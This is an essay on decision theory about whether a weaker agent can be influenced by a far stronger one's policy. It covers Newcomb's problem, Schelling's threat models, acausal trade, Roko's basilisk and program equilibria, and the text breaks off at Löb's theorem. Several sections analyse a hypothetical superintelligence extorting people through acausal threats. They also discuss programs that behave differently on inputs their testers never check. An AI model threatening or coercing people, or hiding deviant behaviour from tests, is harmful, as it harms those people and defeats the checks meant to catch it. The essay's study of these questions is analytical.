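# Can a weaker mind model a far more intelligent one well enough to be influenced by its decision?

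## Newcomb's problem, threats and the origin of the question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on things outside its control, often including a second agent who is trying to predict the first one's choice. Most of the theory treats the two as roughly equal reasoners. A smaller body of work, much of it on internet forums, is about pairs in which one agent has so much more computing power that it can usually predict the other, while the other can hardly predict it.

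Suppose a woman reads that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task, may exist in fifty years. She also reads that it might punish people who knew it was possible and did nothing to bring it about sooner. She can give $10,000 to a group trying to build such a system or keep the money. The AI cannot send her a message, since it does not exist yet, and she cannot calculate what it would do. Should the possible threat affect her choice?

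*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that about once a month a new user contacts the moderators with a fear of such extortion. The post answers partly that a human who vaguely imagines a future AI has not modelled it in enough detail to strike any bargain with it, which leaves open how much detail would be enough.

Below, the woman is the weaker agent and the AI is the stronger one. An agent's policy is what it would do in each situation, including whether it would carry out a threat or keep a promise. The question is what the weaker agent must know about the stronger agent's policy for the stronger agent's actual decision to affect what the weaker agent does.

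### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* gives these payoffs, with the first player's dollars first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | $2, $2 | $0, $3 |
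| **First player defects** | $3, $0 | $1, $1 |

Defecting pays a dollar more whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, each gets $1 instead of the $2 each would get if both cooperated.

If the second player is an exact copy of the first, running the same reasoning on the same information, both make the same choice and get either $2 each or $1 each. Imperfect similarity can also matter. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two players whose choices match 80% of the time. If that rate holds whether a player cooperates or defects, a player who takes it into account expects $1.60 from cooperating (0.8 × 2) and $1.40 from defecting (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3). With these payoffs, defecting has the higher expected payoff if the rate falls below 75%.

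Newcomb's problem replaces the copy with a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969. He credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take that box alone, and left it empty if it expected her to take both.

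| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The player who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more in either column. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. If r is the predictor's accuracy, taking one box does better on average whenever 1,000,000r > 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000, so the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

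The player is a weaker agent than the predictor, but she doesn't need to understand how it works, because she is told its policy and guaranteed that it has already acted on it. The woman with the $10,000 is given neither the policy nor the guarantee.

### What the decision theories advise

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed everything the act cannot cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, not evidence of one. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

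Evidential decision theory recommends the act that the agent would be happiest to learn it had chosen, given everything that this news implies. It therefore recommends taking one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full, and cooperating with an exact copy, because doing so is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under this theory, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs, whether in a copy or in a predictor's model. Such an agent also takes one box and cooperates with a copy of itself. The theory grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier "timeless" decision theory, which was closely related to the cryptographer Wei Dai's "updateless" theory. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen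 before learning its present situation.

Evidential and functional decision theory give different answers when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An evidential decision theorist who can see the million takes both boxes, because she already knows the money is there and her choice can't tell her anything more about it. A functional decision theorist still takes only the box with the million, reasoning that an agent who took both would almost certainly have found that box empty.

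Similar reasoning leads a functional decision theorist to refuse blackmail, since a blackmailer who foresees refusal has no reason to make the threat. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds this advice insane. He considers a victim who could avoid ruin with a single payment of $1. The blackmailer has already made the demand, so the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He adds that a causal decision theorist with enough pride would also refuse, because she would rather see both parties ruined than submit.

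A different objection to functional decision theory matters more when the agents are unequal. The theory relies on logical dependence, in which two choices vary together because both rest on the same computation or argument. To apply it, an agent has to know which other choices depend on its own procedure, and how. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to work out what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output it does not actually give. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) is more sympathetic, but it also concedes that nobody can yet describe, even in principle, how an agent would find out about these dependences. This gap is harmless when the other agent is an exact copy, because the dependence is total by construction, but it matters between a human and a superintelligence, where it is disputed whether any dependence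 exists.

### Schelling on threats and promises

A theory of threats and promises existed well before these puzzles were brought together. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) defined a threat as something the threatener would prefer not to carry out. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is warning him, because she would want to call them in any case. If she tells him that she will shoot, she is threatening him, because she would much prefer not to. Making the threat may gain her something, but once the trespasser has ignored it, carrying it out would only bring about a result she wanted to avoid.

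The threatener therefore needs a commitment, a policy fixed in advance that it will not revise even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener itself. Schelling describes several ways to make one. A threatener can stake its reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to someone whose salary depends on following through. A driver can speed up until he cannot stop. It is easier to bluff, which means letting the other party expect the punishment while having no policy of inflicting it.

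Commitment and bluff both work only through what the other party believes, and Schelling has a small model of how much belief a threat requires. Give the victim a payoff of 0 for complying, 1 for refusing and escaping punishment, and −X for refusing and suffering it. If the victim thinks that punishment follows refusal with probability π, refusing is worth

(1 − π) − πX,

and this is negative whenever π is greater than 1/(1 + X). A punishment of X = 9 requires a belief of just over 10%. At X = 999 a belief of just over 0.1% is enough.

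On the other side, the threatener gets 1 if the victim complies, 0 if the victim refuses and nothing follows, and −Y if it has to punish. Let P be the chance that the threat fails for some reason unrelated to its size. Perhaps the message went astray, or the victim had already committed to refusing. A threat strong enough to work is then worth

1 − P − PπY

to the threatener. With P = 0.1 and Y = 5, a threat of certain punishment is worth 0.4. If X is 9, a threat that carries barely more than a 10% chance of punishment is worth about 0.85. The threatener does best with the smallest probability that still frightens the victim. And if P were zero the size of the threat would not matter, since the threatener would never have to act on it.

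Schelling contrasts threats with promises. A threatener loses something when the threat fails, whereas a promiser gives something up when the promise succeeds. Someone who promises more than necessary therefore gives up the excess every time the promise works. The threatener is tempted to go back on their word after the other party refuses, and the promiser is tempted after the other party has done its share.

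A threat also works only if it reaches its target. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot contact the family. A person may therefore deter a threat by making herself unreachable. Schelling adds that she must do this before the threatener commits, because being out of town when a messenger brings an already binding threat does her no good. Real ignorance or disbelief may protect her better than pretence because it is more convincing, but if the threatener doesn't notice it and commits anyway, both sides lose.

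Promises also have to be believed, and this can be hard to achieve even when both parties want it. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would gladly release his prisoner in return for her silence, which she would gladly give. They may find no way to make her promise binding unless she commits a crime in front of him that he could later use against her. When the stakes can be divided, the parties can proceed in small steps. If two donors will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross only if the other does, they can take turns paying in instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment.

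Nearly all of these remedies need a court, a later meeting between the parties, or some way to see whether the other side has done its part. The woman with the $10,000 has none of these, and she will probably be dead, or long past the point of decision, before there is anything to observe.

### Influence without contact

The remaining kind of influence is acausal, in which one agent's decision affects another's through their reasoning about each other, with no signal passing between them. The simplest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma played against an exact copy. LessWrong's page on acausal trade traces the idea to Douglas Hofstadter, who used "superrationality" for players who expect everyone else to reason as they do. In his example, twenty players who cannot communicate can each ask for a billion dollars, but a player gets it only if nobody else asks. If they all reason alike, the best rule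 is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one of them does. Gary Drescher extended the idea from identical agents to similar ones, each of which can use its own behaviour as a guide to the other's.

Acausal trade doesn't require the agents to be similar either. Two agents who never meet and have different goals each do something the other wants, because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. One can live in the other's future. Neither has to know that the other exists, as long as each assigns some probability to it.

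Acausal trade seems to require knowledge on both sides because, with no court, reputation or retaliation, either agent could take the benefit and give nothing in return. The only deterrent is that the other agent would have predicted the cheating and withheld its own contribution. If the other agent cannot tell a cheat from an honest partner, nothing deters cheating. LessWrong's page on acausal trade accordingly requires that the agents be intelligent enough to predict each other. It also requires that the weaker agent be able to do something valuable enough to the stronger one to make the trade worthwhile.

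The same holds for a threat. An agent that carries out a punishment after the fact gives something up and gains nothing in return, unless the victim's earlier behaviour somehow depended on the punishment.

### Roko's post of 2010

In July 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko applied this structure to humans and a superintelligence. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains the reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first and knows Bob's source code exactly. Bob, who will exist later, is a program that does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Because Alice can read this in the code, Bob's threat can affect her before he exists. If Bob followed causal decision theory, the threat would fail, because he would see no point in punishing a choice that had already been made, and Alice could read that in the code too. If he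 followed timeless or updateless decision theory, he might reason differently. By modelling him accurately, Alice has in effect a copy of his code in her head, so their decisions are correlated.

Roko applied this to a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky had suggested that a safe superintelligence might pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Roko argued that such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, and might therefore have a policy of punishing people who knew about existential risks but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. He thought it would single out people who had considered this very argument, since they had the best chance of mentally simulating its source code. He meant this as an objection to Yudkowsky's proposal, and concluded that nobody should build such an AI.

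Most of those who commented on the post rejected the argument because, once the AI existed, punishing anyone for past decisions would only waste its resources. Yudkowsky answered angrily, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic from the site for several years. In 2014 he wrote that nobody on Earth knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to such a threat. The ban drew attention to the argument. The website RationalWiki became the main source on the affair and spread the assumption that LessWrong's users had accepted the argument. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* ran an article on it. The name "Roko's basilisk" comes from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly put the hearer in danger. According to the Alignment Forum's page, outside writers who describe LessWrong's users as seriously worried have cited no evidence beyond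 the moderation itself.

### Prediction and dependence

The story of Alice and Bob combines two questions that can have different answers when the weaker agent is a human being: whether the weaker agent can predict the stronger one, and whether that prediction depends on what the stronger agent actually decides. For Alice, the answer to both is yes, because reading Bob's source code tells her what he will do, and different code would have told her something different.

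Someone might instead come away from a film 95% sure that any superintelligence would punish those who had not helped it, and hand over her money as a result. If the AI that eventually exists would punish them, her prediction was right. But she would have been just as sure, and handed over the same money, if the AI had been harmless. The AI's actual policy therefore had no effect on her, and the AI gains nothing by carrying out the punishment.

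A very poor forecaster, by contrast, can be influenced by the AI's decision. Imagine a man who puts the chance of punishment at 2% when the AI would punish him and at 1% when it would not. The first estimate is badly wrong. Yet if the punishment has a size of X = 65 in Schelling's model, he starts to comply when he puts the chance of punishment at 1/66, or about 1.5%, which lies between his two estimates. He therefore complies when the AI would punish him and refuses when it would not. In general, how far apart the two estimates must be depends on what each side stands to gain and lose.

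## What a model must do for the stronger agent's decision to matter

The man who put the chance of punishment at 2% or 1% was a bad forecaster, but his behaviour matched the AI's policy perfectly. Most weaker agents will sometimes comply with an AI that would not have punished them, and sometimes refuse one that does. A simple model shows how often they can make these errors before the stronger agent does better by not punishing anyone.

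### A threat that the weaker agent may misread

The stronger agent chooses in advance between two policies, "execute", which means punishing the weaker agent if it refuses, and "bluff", which means never punishing it. The weaker agent cannot observe the policy, so it guesses as well as its reasoning allows, and it complies if it guesses "execute". Let p be the probability that it guesses "execute" when the policy is to execute, and q the probability that it guesses "execute" when the policy is to bluff. The difference p − q is the weaker agent's discrimination.

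Compliance is worth G to the stronger agent. Punishing costs it K, which it pays only after a refusal. (A promise costs its maker when it succeeds, as the lecture notes *credible commitments* point out, so the condition for promises is different.) On average, executing pays

pG − (1 − p)K

and bluffing pays qG. Executing is therefore better only if

(p − q)G > (1 − p)K.

The left side is the extra compliance the stronger agent gets by meaning the threat. The right side is what it spends on punishing a weaker agent who refuses anyway.

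With G = 1, the payoff from executing equals Schelling's value for a threat of certain punishment, which he compared with making no threat and getting nothing. Here the payoff must beat a higher baseline, because an AI with no policy of punishing still collects from everyone who mistakenly fears it. Bluffing takes no effort for an AI that does not exist yet and cannot send messages.

Some figures with G = 100 and K = 10:

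| p | q | Executing pays | Bluffing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 56 | 50 |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 47.2 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 94.5 | 95 |
| 0.12 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 1 |

A weaker agent with p and q both at 0.95 expects punishment 95% of the time, whether or not the AI would punish it, so the stronger agent saves money by being harmless. At p = 0.12 and q = 0.01, the weaker agent misses 88% of the AIs that would punish it, but carrying out the punishment is still the better policy. When p equals q, carrying out the punishment is worse than bluffing by (1 − p)K, so bluffing is at least as good however little the punishment costs.

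The required discrimination depends on the ratio of K to G. Rearranging the inequality gives

p − q > (1 − q)K/(G + K).

If q is 0.5 and the stronger agent loses a tenth as much by punishing as it gains from compliance, p has to exceed q by about 4.5 percentage points. If it loses as much as it gains, the gap has to be more than 25 points, and if it loses a hundredth as much, half a point is enough. A superintelligence might lose very little by punishing, but one person's $10,000 might also be worth very little to it.

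In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968, first given as a lecture in 1959), Ellsberg describes a similar contest in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He lists four ways to make the threat believable when the punishment would also hurt the threatener: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or be or seem irrational.

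A binding that the victim can inspect raises p without changing q, because a bluffer has no binding to show. However, *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) contains an example in which limited observation completely eliminates commitment power. Appearing irrational raises both p and q, because a bluffer can appear irrational too. It increases compliance without giving the threatener any more reason to punish.

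A forfeit penalizes bluffing. If a bluffer loses F each time it lets a refusal go unpunished, its expected payoff is qG − (1 − q)F. When p equals q, carrying out the threat is better than bluffing if F exceeds K. The threatener punishes to keep its forfeit, so the victim doesn't need to distinguish bluffers from threateners who would punish. But someone has to hold the forfeit and collect it, and no one can do that for the woman with the $10,000 and an AI fifty years away.

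### When the reading changes the choice

So far the weaker agent has complied whenever it read the threat as real. An agent that weighs what it stands to lose will comply only if that reading raises its estimate of how likely the threat is to be real past the point where complying becomes worthwhile.

Suppose the weaker agent loses 10 by complying and 20 if punished, so it complies when it puts the probability of punishment above one half. It starts from even odds, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 as before. If it reads the threat as real, its estimate rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%, and it complies. If it reads the threat as a bluff, its estimate falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%, and it refuses. The stronger agent's policy therefore changes the chance that the weaker agent complies.

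If the punishment rises to 50, the weaker agent complies whenever it puts the probability above 20%. Both 55% and 44% are well above that, so it complies whatever it reads. With a punishment of 15, the cutoff is two thirds, so it refuses whatever it reads. A reading this weak changes the choice only if the punishment is between about 18 and 22.5. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the range is from about 11 to 100.

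If the weaker agent complies whatever it reads, the stronger agent gets 100 whether its policy is to carry out the threat or to bluff. Any chance of refusal makes bluffing the better policy. Perhaps one person in a thousand never hears of the demand, or has no money to give. The stronger agent loses 10 by punishing that person and gains nothing. A bigger threat can therefore frighten more people into complying while removing the stronger agent's reason to carry it out.

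The weaker agent may notice this. Even odds were only an assumption, and an agent that sees how little the stronger agent would gain by carrying out the punishment should start with a lower estimate of the chance that it will. With a punishment of 50, the weaker agent's reading of the stronger one determines whether it refuses if its starting estimate is between about 17% and 24%. Below that range, it refuses regardless of the reading. With a punishment of 10,000, the range is roughly 0.08% to 0.13%. A larger punishment lowers the range but does not make it proportionally wider.

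This matters for threats against a whole population. Suppose 5% of people are close enough to their cutoffs that a reading decides their choice, and the other 95% refuse whatever they read. Across the population, p is 0.03 and q is 0.025. Executing the threat yields 3 − 9.7 = −6.7 per person, and bluffing yields 2.5. Roko's AI singles out people who have considered his argument. It would avoid most of this loss if those were the people whose choices depended on their readings, and if it could identify them.

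### Correlation through a common cause

The inequality applies only if p and q differ because the stronger agent's policy differs, with everything else held fixed. A common cause can produce a similar gap even when the policy has no effect on the weaker agent.

In a hypothetical example, popular culture is full of vengeful machines in half of all possible histories. In those histories, people expect punishment 60% of the time, and the AI that eventually arises has learned from the same stories and punishes refusal 90% of the time. In the other half, people expect punishment 40% of the time and the AI punishes refusal 10% of the time. Across all histories, people expect punishment in 58% of the cases where the AI would punish and in 42% of the cases where it would not. With G = 100 and K = 10, executing appears to yield 53.8 and bluffing 42.

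But an AI that knows which history it belongs to does better by bluffing than by executing. In the vengeful history, 60% of people comply whatever the AI decides, so executing yields 56 and bluffing yields 60. In the other history, executing yields 34 and bluffing yields 40.

An AI that followed evidential decision theory and knew nothing of its own past might execute based on the pooled figures. A superintelligence could presumably look up which films people had watched. The correlation would then disappear, just as a player who can see into Newcomb's boxes learns nothing more about their contents from her own choice. For the policy to influence the weaker agent, p must exceed q even after the stronger agent has accounted for all such background facts.

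### Policies that respond to a single number

The moral philosopher David Gauthier proposed a related condition. He argued that it can be rational to be a "constrained maximizer", someone who cooperates with other constrained maximizers but not with cheats. People need not be transparent, but they must be "translucent" enough for others to tell the two dispositions apart more often than by chance. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) examined how translucent they would have to be, allowing that cheats sometimes exploit cooperators by accident. He concluded that the argument still fails as an account of rational strategic choice, and suggested that it may apply only to one actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

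Much the same objection applies to the threat model above. Its weaker agent reacts to readings by an assumed rule, which may not be the best response to a stronger agent that has anticipated it. The natural fix is to let both sides choose their policies.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, did this with very little information on either side. Two players each submit a policy for a Prisoner's Dilemma, and before acting, each policy receives one number that measures how different the two policies are. In their example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Each policy consists of a threshold, and it cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus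 a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers hers to 0.8, hoping to exploit the other. Each policy now receives a number between 0.2 and 1.2. Her policy defects 40% of the time, but the other player's now defects 20% of the time. Her average payoff falls from 3 to 2.8. Neither player can do better by changing only her own threshold from 1, so the original pair is a Nash equilibrium.

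The number can carry even less information. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a signal of 0 or 1 is enough to sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure against an opponent trying to minimize her payoff. In their construction, each player sees a 0 if the other has submitted the agreed policy and a 1 if not. Each policy plays its agreed part when the signal is 0 and holds the other player to the lowest payoff it can when the signal is 1. But if the signal never varies, the only equilibria are those of the original game.

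One bit about the other agent can therefore be more useful than many facts about it, provided that the bit changes when the agent's policy does. The theorem assumes such a bit is available and allows any rule for producing it, including rules that only a perfect inspector could apply.

An agent that has such a signal must also learn to use it, which is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a more complex dilemma in which full cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. Networks that started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other ended at or near mutual defection in all 26 runs. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents, 26 of 28 runs settled on partial cooperation, and the average score over all the runs was about −2.77.

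### Transparency maps and undetectable deviations

A similarity score is only one kind of partial information. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general treatment. It begins with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself form an equilibrium, because a player who submitted any other program would face defection.

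They then replace the other player's code with a belief about it. Let Σ be the finite set of programs that a player may submit. A transparency map τ assigns to each program in Σ a probability distribution over Σ. If the second player submits program π, the first player's program receives τ(π) as input and must act on it. If τ(π) puts all its weight on π, this belief is certain and correct. If τ(π) is the same for every π, the input gives no information about which program the second player submitted.

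The belief depends on the program the other player submitted, but it does not have to be accurate. For example, the map that produces the belief could always label cooperative programs "hostile" and hostile programs "cooperative". A player who knows this can still respond correctly to the other player's actual program by writing one that cooperates when the label is "hostile" and defects when it is "cooperative".

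An undetectable deviation is a change in what an agent does that leaves everything the other party can observe unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues define the condition for a whole game. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program π she might submit, every belief μ she might receive and every action x, there is another program ρ such that

- the other player's program receives the same belief about ρ as about π, and
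- ρ plays x on receiving μ.

Their example is a program that the other player can only test. If the tests use a fixed set of inputs, the program can behave in any way on other inputs without being any easier to catch.

Under the main theorem about partial transparency, if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game's pure equilibria (those without randomisation) produce exactly the same outcomes as the original game's pure Nash equilibria. What the programs learn about each other then doesn't affect which outcomes pure equilibria can produce.

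To prove this, suppose that in equilibrium the first player's program plays a and the second player's plays b. Let x be the first player's best action against b. Since she has undetectable deviations, she can switch to a program that plays x but gives the second player's program the same belief as before, so it still plays b. The switch gives her the payoff of x against b. This cannot exceed her equilibrium payoff, so a must also be a best action against b. The same argument applies to the second player, so a and b form an equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, players can always reach an equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore their input and play the equilibrium actions.

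In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only outcome left is mutual defection. A threat is less clear-cut. Take the earlier figures, with a punishment of 20, and treat the stronger agent's two policies as its actions. The weaker agent's payoff comes first:

| | Stronger agent executes | Stronger agent bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker agent complies** | −10, 100 | −10, 100 |
| **Weaker agent refuses** | −20, −10 | 0, 0 |

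This game has two pure equilibria. In one, the weaker agent refuses and the stronger agent bluffs. In the other, the weaker agent complies and the stronger agent executes. The theorem does not rule out the second equilibrium, but it holds only because the stronger agent gets 100 from either policy when the weaker agent is sure to comply. If there is any chance of refusal, the stronger agent does better by bluffing, and the weaker agent then does better by refusing. The second equilibrium also assumes that the weaker agent correctly expects execution, although it cannot learn this from anything it observes.

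A one-sided version of the result is more useful for unequal agents. The argument about the first player doesn't depend on the second player having undetectable deviations. So even if only the stronger agent can deviate without being detected, its action in any pure equilibrium must be a best response to the weaker agent's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stronger agent therefore defects, even if it can read the weaker agent's program line by line. The weaker agent defects too, since a program that always defects guarantees it at least the payoff of mutual defection.

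### Partial transparency in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The theorem applies only when a player can change what it does without leaving any trace. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria of a Prisoner's Dilemma at many levels of transparency to see what happens when there are traces. Each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and the player it exploited got −1.

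Players chose among eight programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, four that run the other program against test opponents before deciding, and two that search for proofs about how the other program will act. Each program received the probability that it was facing each of the eight. It worked out which opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of their identity, and cooperated if their probabilities added up to at least α, which the researchers call caution. If those probabilities total 70%, a program with a caution of 0.6 cooperates and one with a caution of 0.8 defects.

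The researchers built two families of transparency maps. In both, the belief concentrates on programs that resemble the one submitted. The behavioural family measures resemblance by how many opponents in the set two programs act differently against. The syntactic family measures it by how many edits turn one program's code into the other's, adjusted for length. To compare the families, they expressed transparency as t, the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so at t = 0.5 a signal supplies 1.5 bits on average.

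They varied t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step they listed every equilibrium and ran simulations from 1,000 random starting populations. In the simulations, programs that earned more than average became more common. The table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

| Caution | Behavioural maps | Syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
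| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With behavioural maps and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. One step higher, at 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and all the simulated populations reach it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges in the behavioural family, where they cycle and mutual cooperation averages about 20%. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even at full transparency, but no simulated population above a threshold ended there.

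A caution of 1 needs full transparency. At any lower level of transparency, these maps assign some probability to every program, so a program that requires certainty always assigns some probability to an opponent it would not cooperate with.

Cooperation can remain impossible even when every deviation is detectable. When t is above 0, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so neither player can switch programs unnoticed. But at a caution of 0.8, cooperation is possible only once almost half of the uncertainty is removed. Similarly, in the threat model at p = 0.52 and q = 0.5, the weaker agent can detect something, but too little to make executing worthwhile.

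The exact thresholds deserve less weight than the pattern because they come from a single set of eight programs, and two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. The figures assume one answer to that problem. If the other answer is right, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in isolated ranges of low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues therefore do not claim a single threshold in that case.

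The experiments also treat the two players as equals. Both receive information through the same map, and all the programs that search for proofs have the same limit on proof length. The players get the map's information without having to work it out, whereas a human trying to anticipate a superintelligence would have to reason her way to a belief about its decision.

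## Simulating the stronger agent or proving facts about it

Even if the weaker agent has a complete copy of the stronger agent's program, it still has to work out what the program will do. The obvious method is to run the program on the situation in question, but that takes as many steps as the stronger agent would take itself. If the weaker agent lacks the computing power for that, it has to get the answer with less work.

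### The diagonal argument

Take any predictor that reads a program's source code and, within a million steps, outputs a guess at whether the program will cooperate or defect. A programmer can always write a program that the predictor gets wrong:

1. The program contains a copy of the predictor and can reproduce its own source code, which is a standard programming trick.
2. It runs the predictor on that source code, which takes at most a million steps.
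3. If the predictor outputs "cooperate", the program defects. If the predictor outputs "defect", the program cooperates.

The predictor is wrong about this program whatever it outputs. The program needs only slightly more than the predictor's million steps. A predictor with two million steps would also fail, because the programmer can write a new program that defeats it the same way. If the predictor guesses at random, a somewhat larger program can calculate the odds of each guess and take the action the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor is right at most half the time.

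Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and Alan Turing used one to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The argument rules out a predictor that is right about every larger program, but a particular large program may still be easy to predict. If a trillion-line program begins with an instruction to cooperate and stop, anyone who reads the first line knows what it will do.

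The unpredictable program also has to do the opposite of what the predictor expects, even when that leaves it worse off. In the threat model, it would bluff when the weaker agent expected punishment and punish when the weaker agent expected a bluff. It would do at least as well by always bluffing, since punishing after a refusal only makes it worse off. The weaker agent could predict that policy without any calculation.

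### Programs that simulate each other

Simulation has a different problem when the stronger agent's choice depends on the weaker one's. If each agent simulates the other to predict what it will do, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first again, and so on, so neither ever acts.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ended this regress with a program called ε-grounded Fair Bot. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each nested run has a probability ε of being the last. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that called it copies that action, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

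The chance of exactly n nested calls is (1 − ε)ⁿε, so the average is (1 − ε)/ε, or 9 calls at ε = 0.1 and 99 at ε = 0.01. A smaller ε requires more computation but reduces the loss against a program that always defects. With the dollar payoffs from the first section, a player who switches to such a program earns 1 + 2ε instead of 2, so switching loses money if ε is below one half.

Random stopping ends the regress, but it does not reduce the computation each call needs. If the stronger agent plans for 10²⁰ steps before it acts, a weaker agent that can run only 10¹² steps cannot finish one call. If the stronger agent instead uses an ε-grounded Fair Bot for this decision, each call runs a few lines of code, however powerful the stronger agent's hardware is.

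The method also fails with three players. Each program that does not stop immediately has to run two others, so each call produces 2 − 2ε new calls on average. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.8 new calls, which compounds to about 357 calls at the tenth level alone.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players, giving them the sequence with some opening numbers removed. The simulated programs have lower counts, so the simulations can't nest deeper than the original count.

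Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation with this shared sequence can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than the others could limit her to. They also prove that if each program has only its own private random numbers, no simulation-based program can sustain every outcome that programs comparing source code can. The programs they propose still can, apart from borderline cases, when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action.

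One of their examples shows why a player may need to simulate more than one opponent. Three players get 6 each if all cooperate, and the second player gets 11 if she alone defects. The first player can fine her 3, but that still leaves her with 8. Her payoff falls to 5 only if the third player also defects. But a third player who defects to punish her acts the same as one who defects out of greed, so a first player who has simulated only one of the others cannot tell which of them to fine.

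### Searching for a proof

A proof can establish what a program does without running it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot(k), as Duclaux and colleagues write it, checks whether each string of up to k symbols is a valid proof that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. Searching for a proof up to a fixed length is called bounded proof search.

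If the proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects. But a failed search doesn't show that the other program will defect. A limit of k = 10 is too short for a proof about even the simplest program, while a limit of a billion, about 200,000 pages, leaves plenty of room.

DupocBot is also less fragile than a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because DupocBot needs only a proof about what the other program does. A program that requires an exact copy would defect if someone changed a single character in the other program.

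Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, provided k is large enough. The reasoning seems circular, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% expected the proof search to run out and the program to defect.

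### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and to any claim C. If the system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can prove C.

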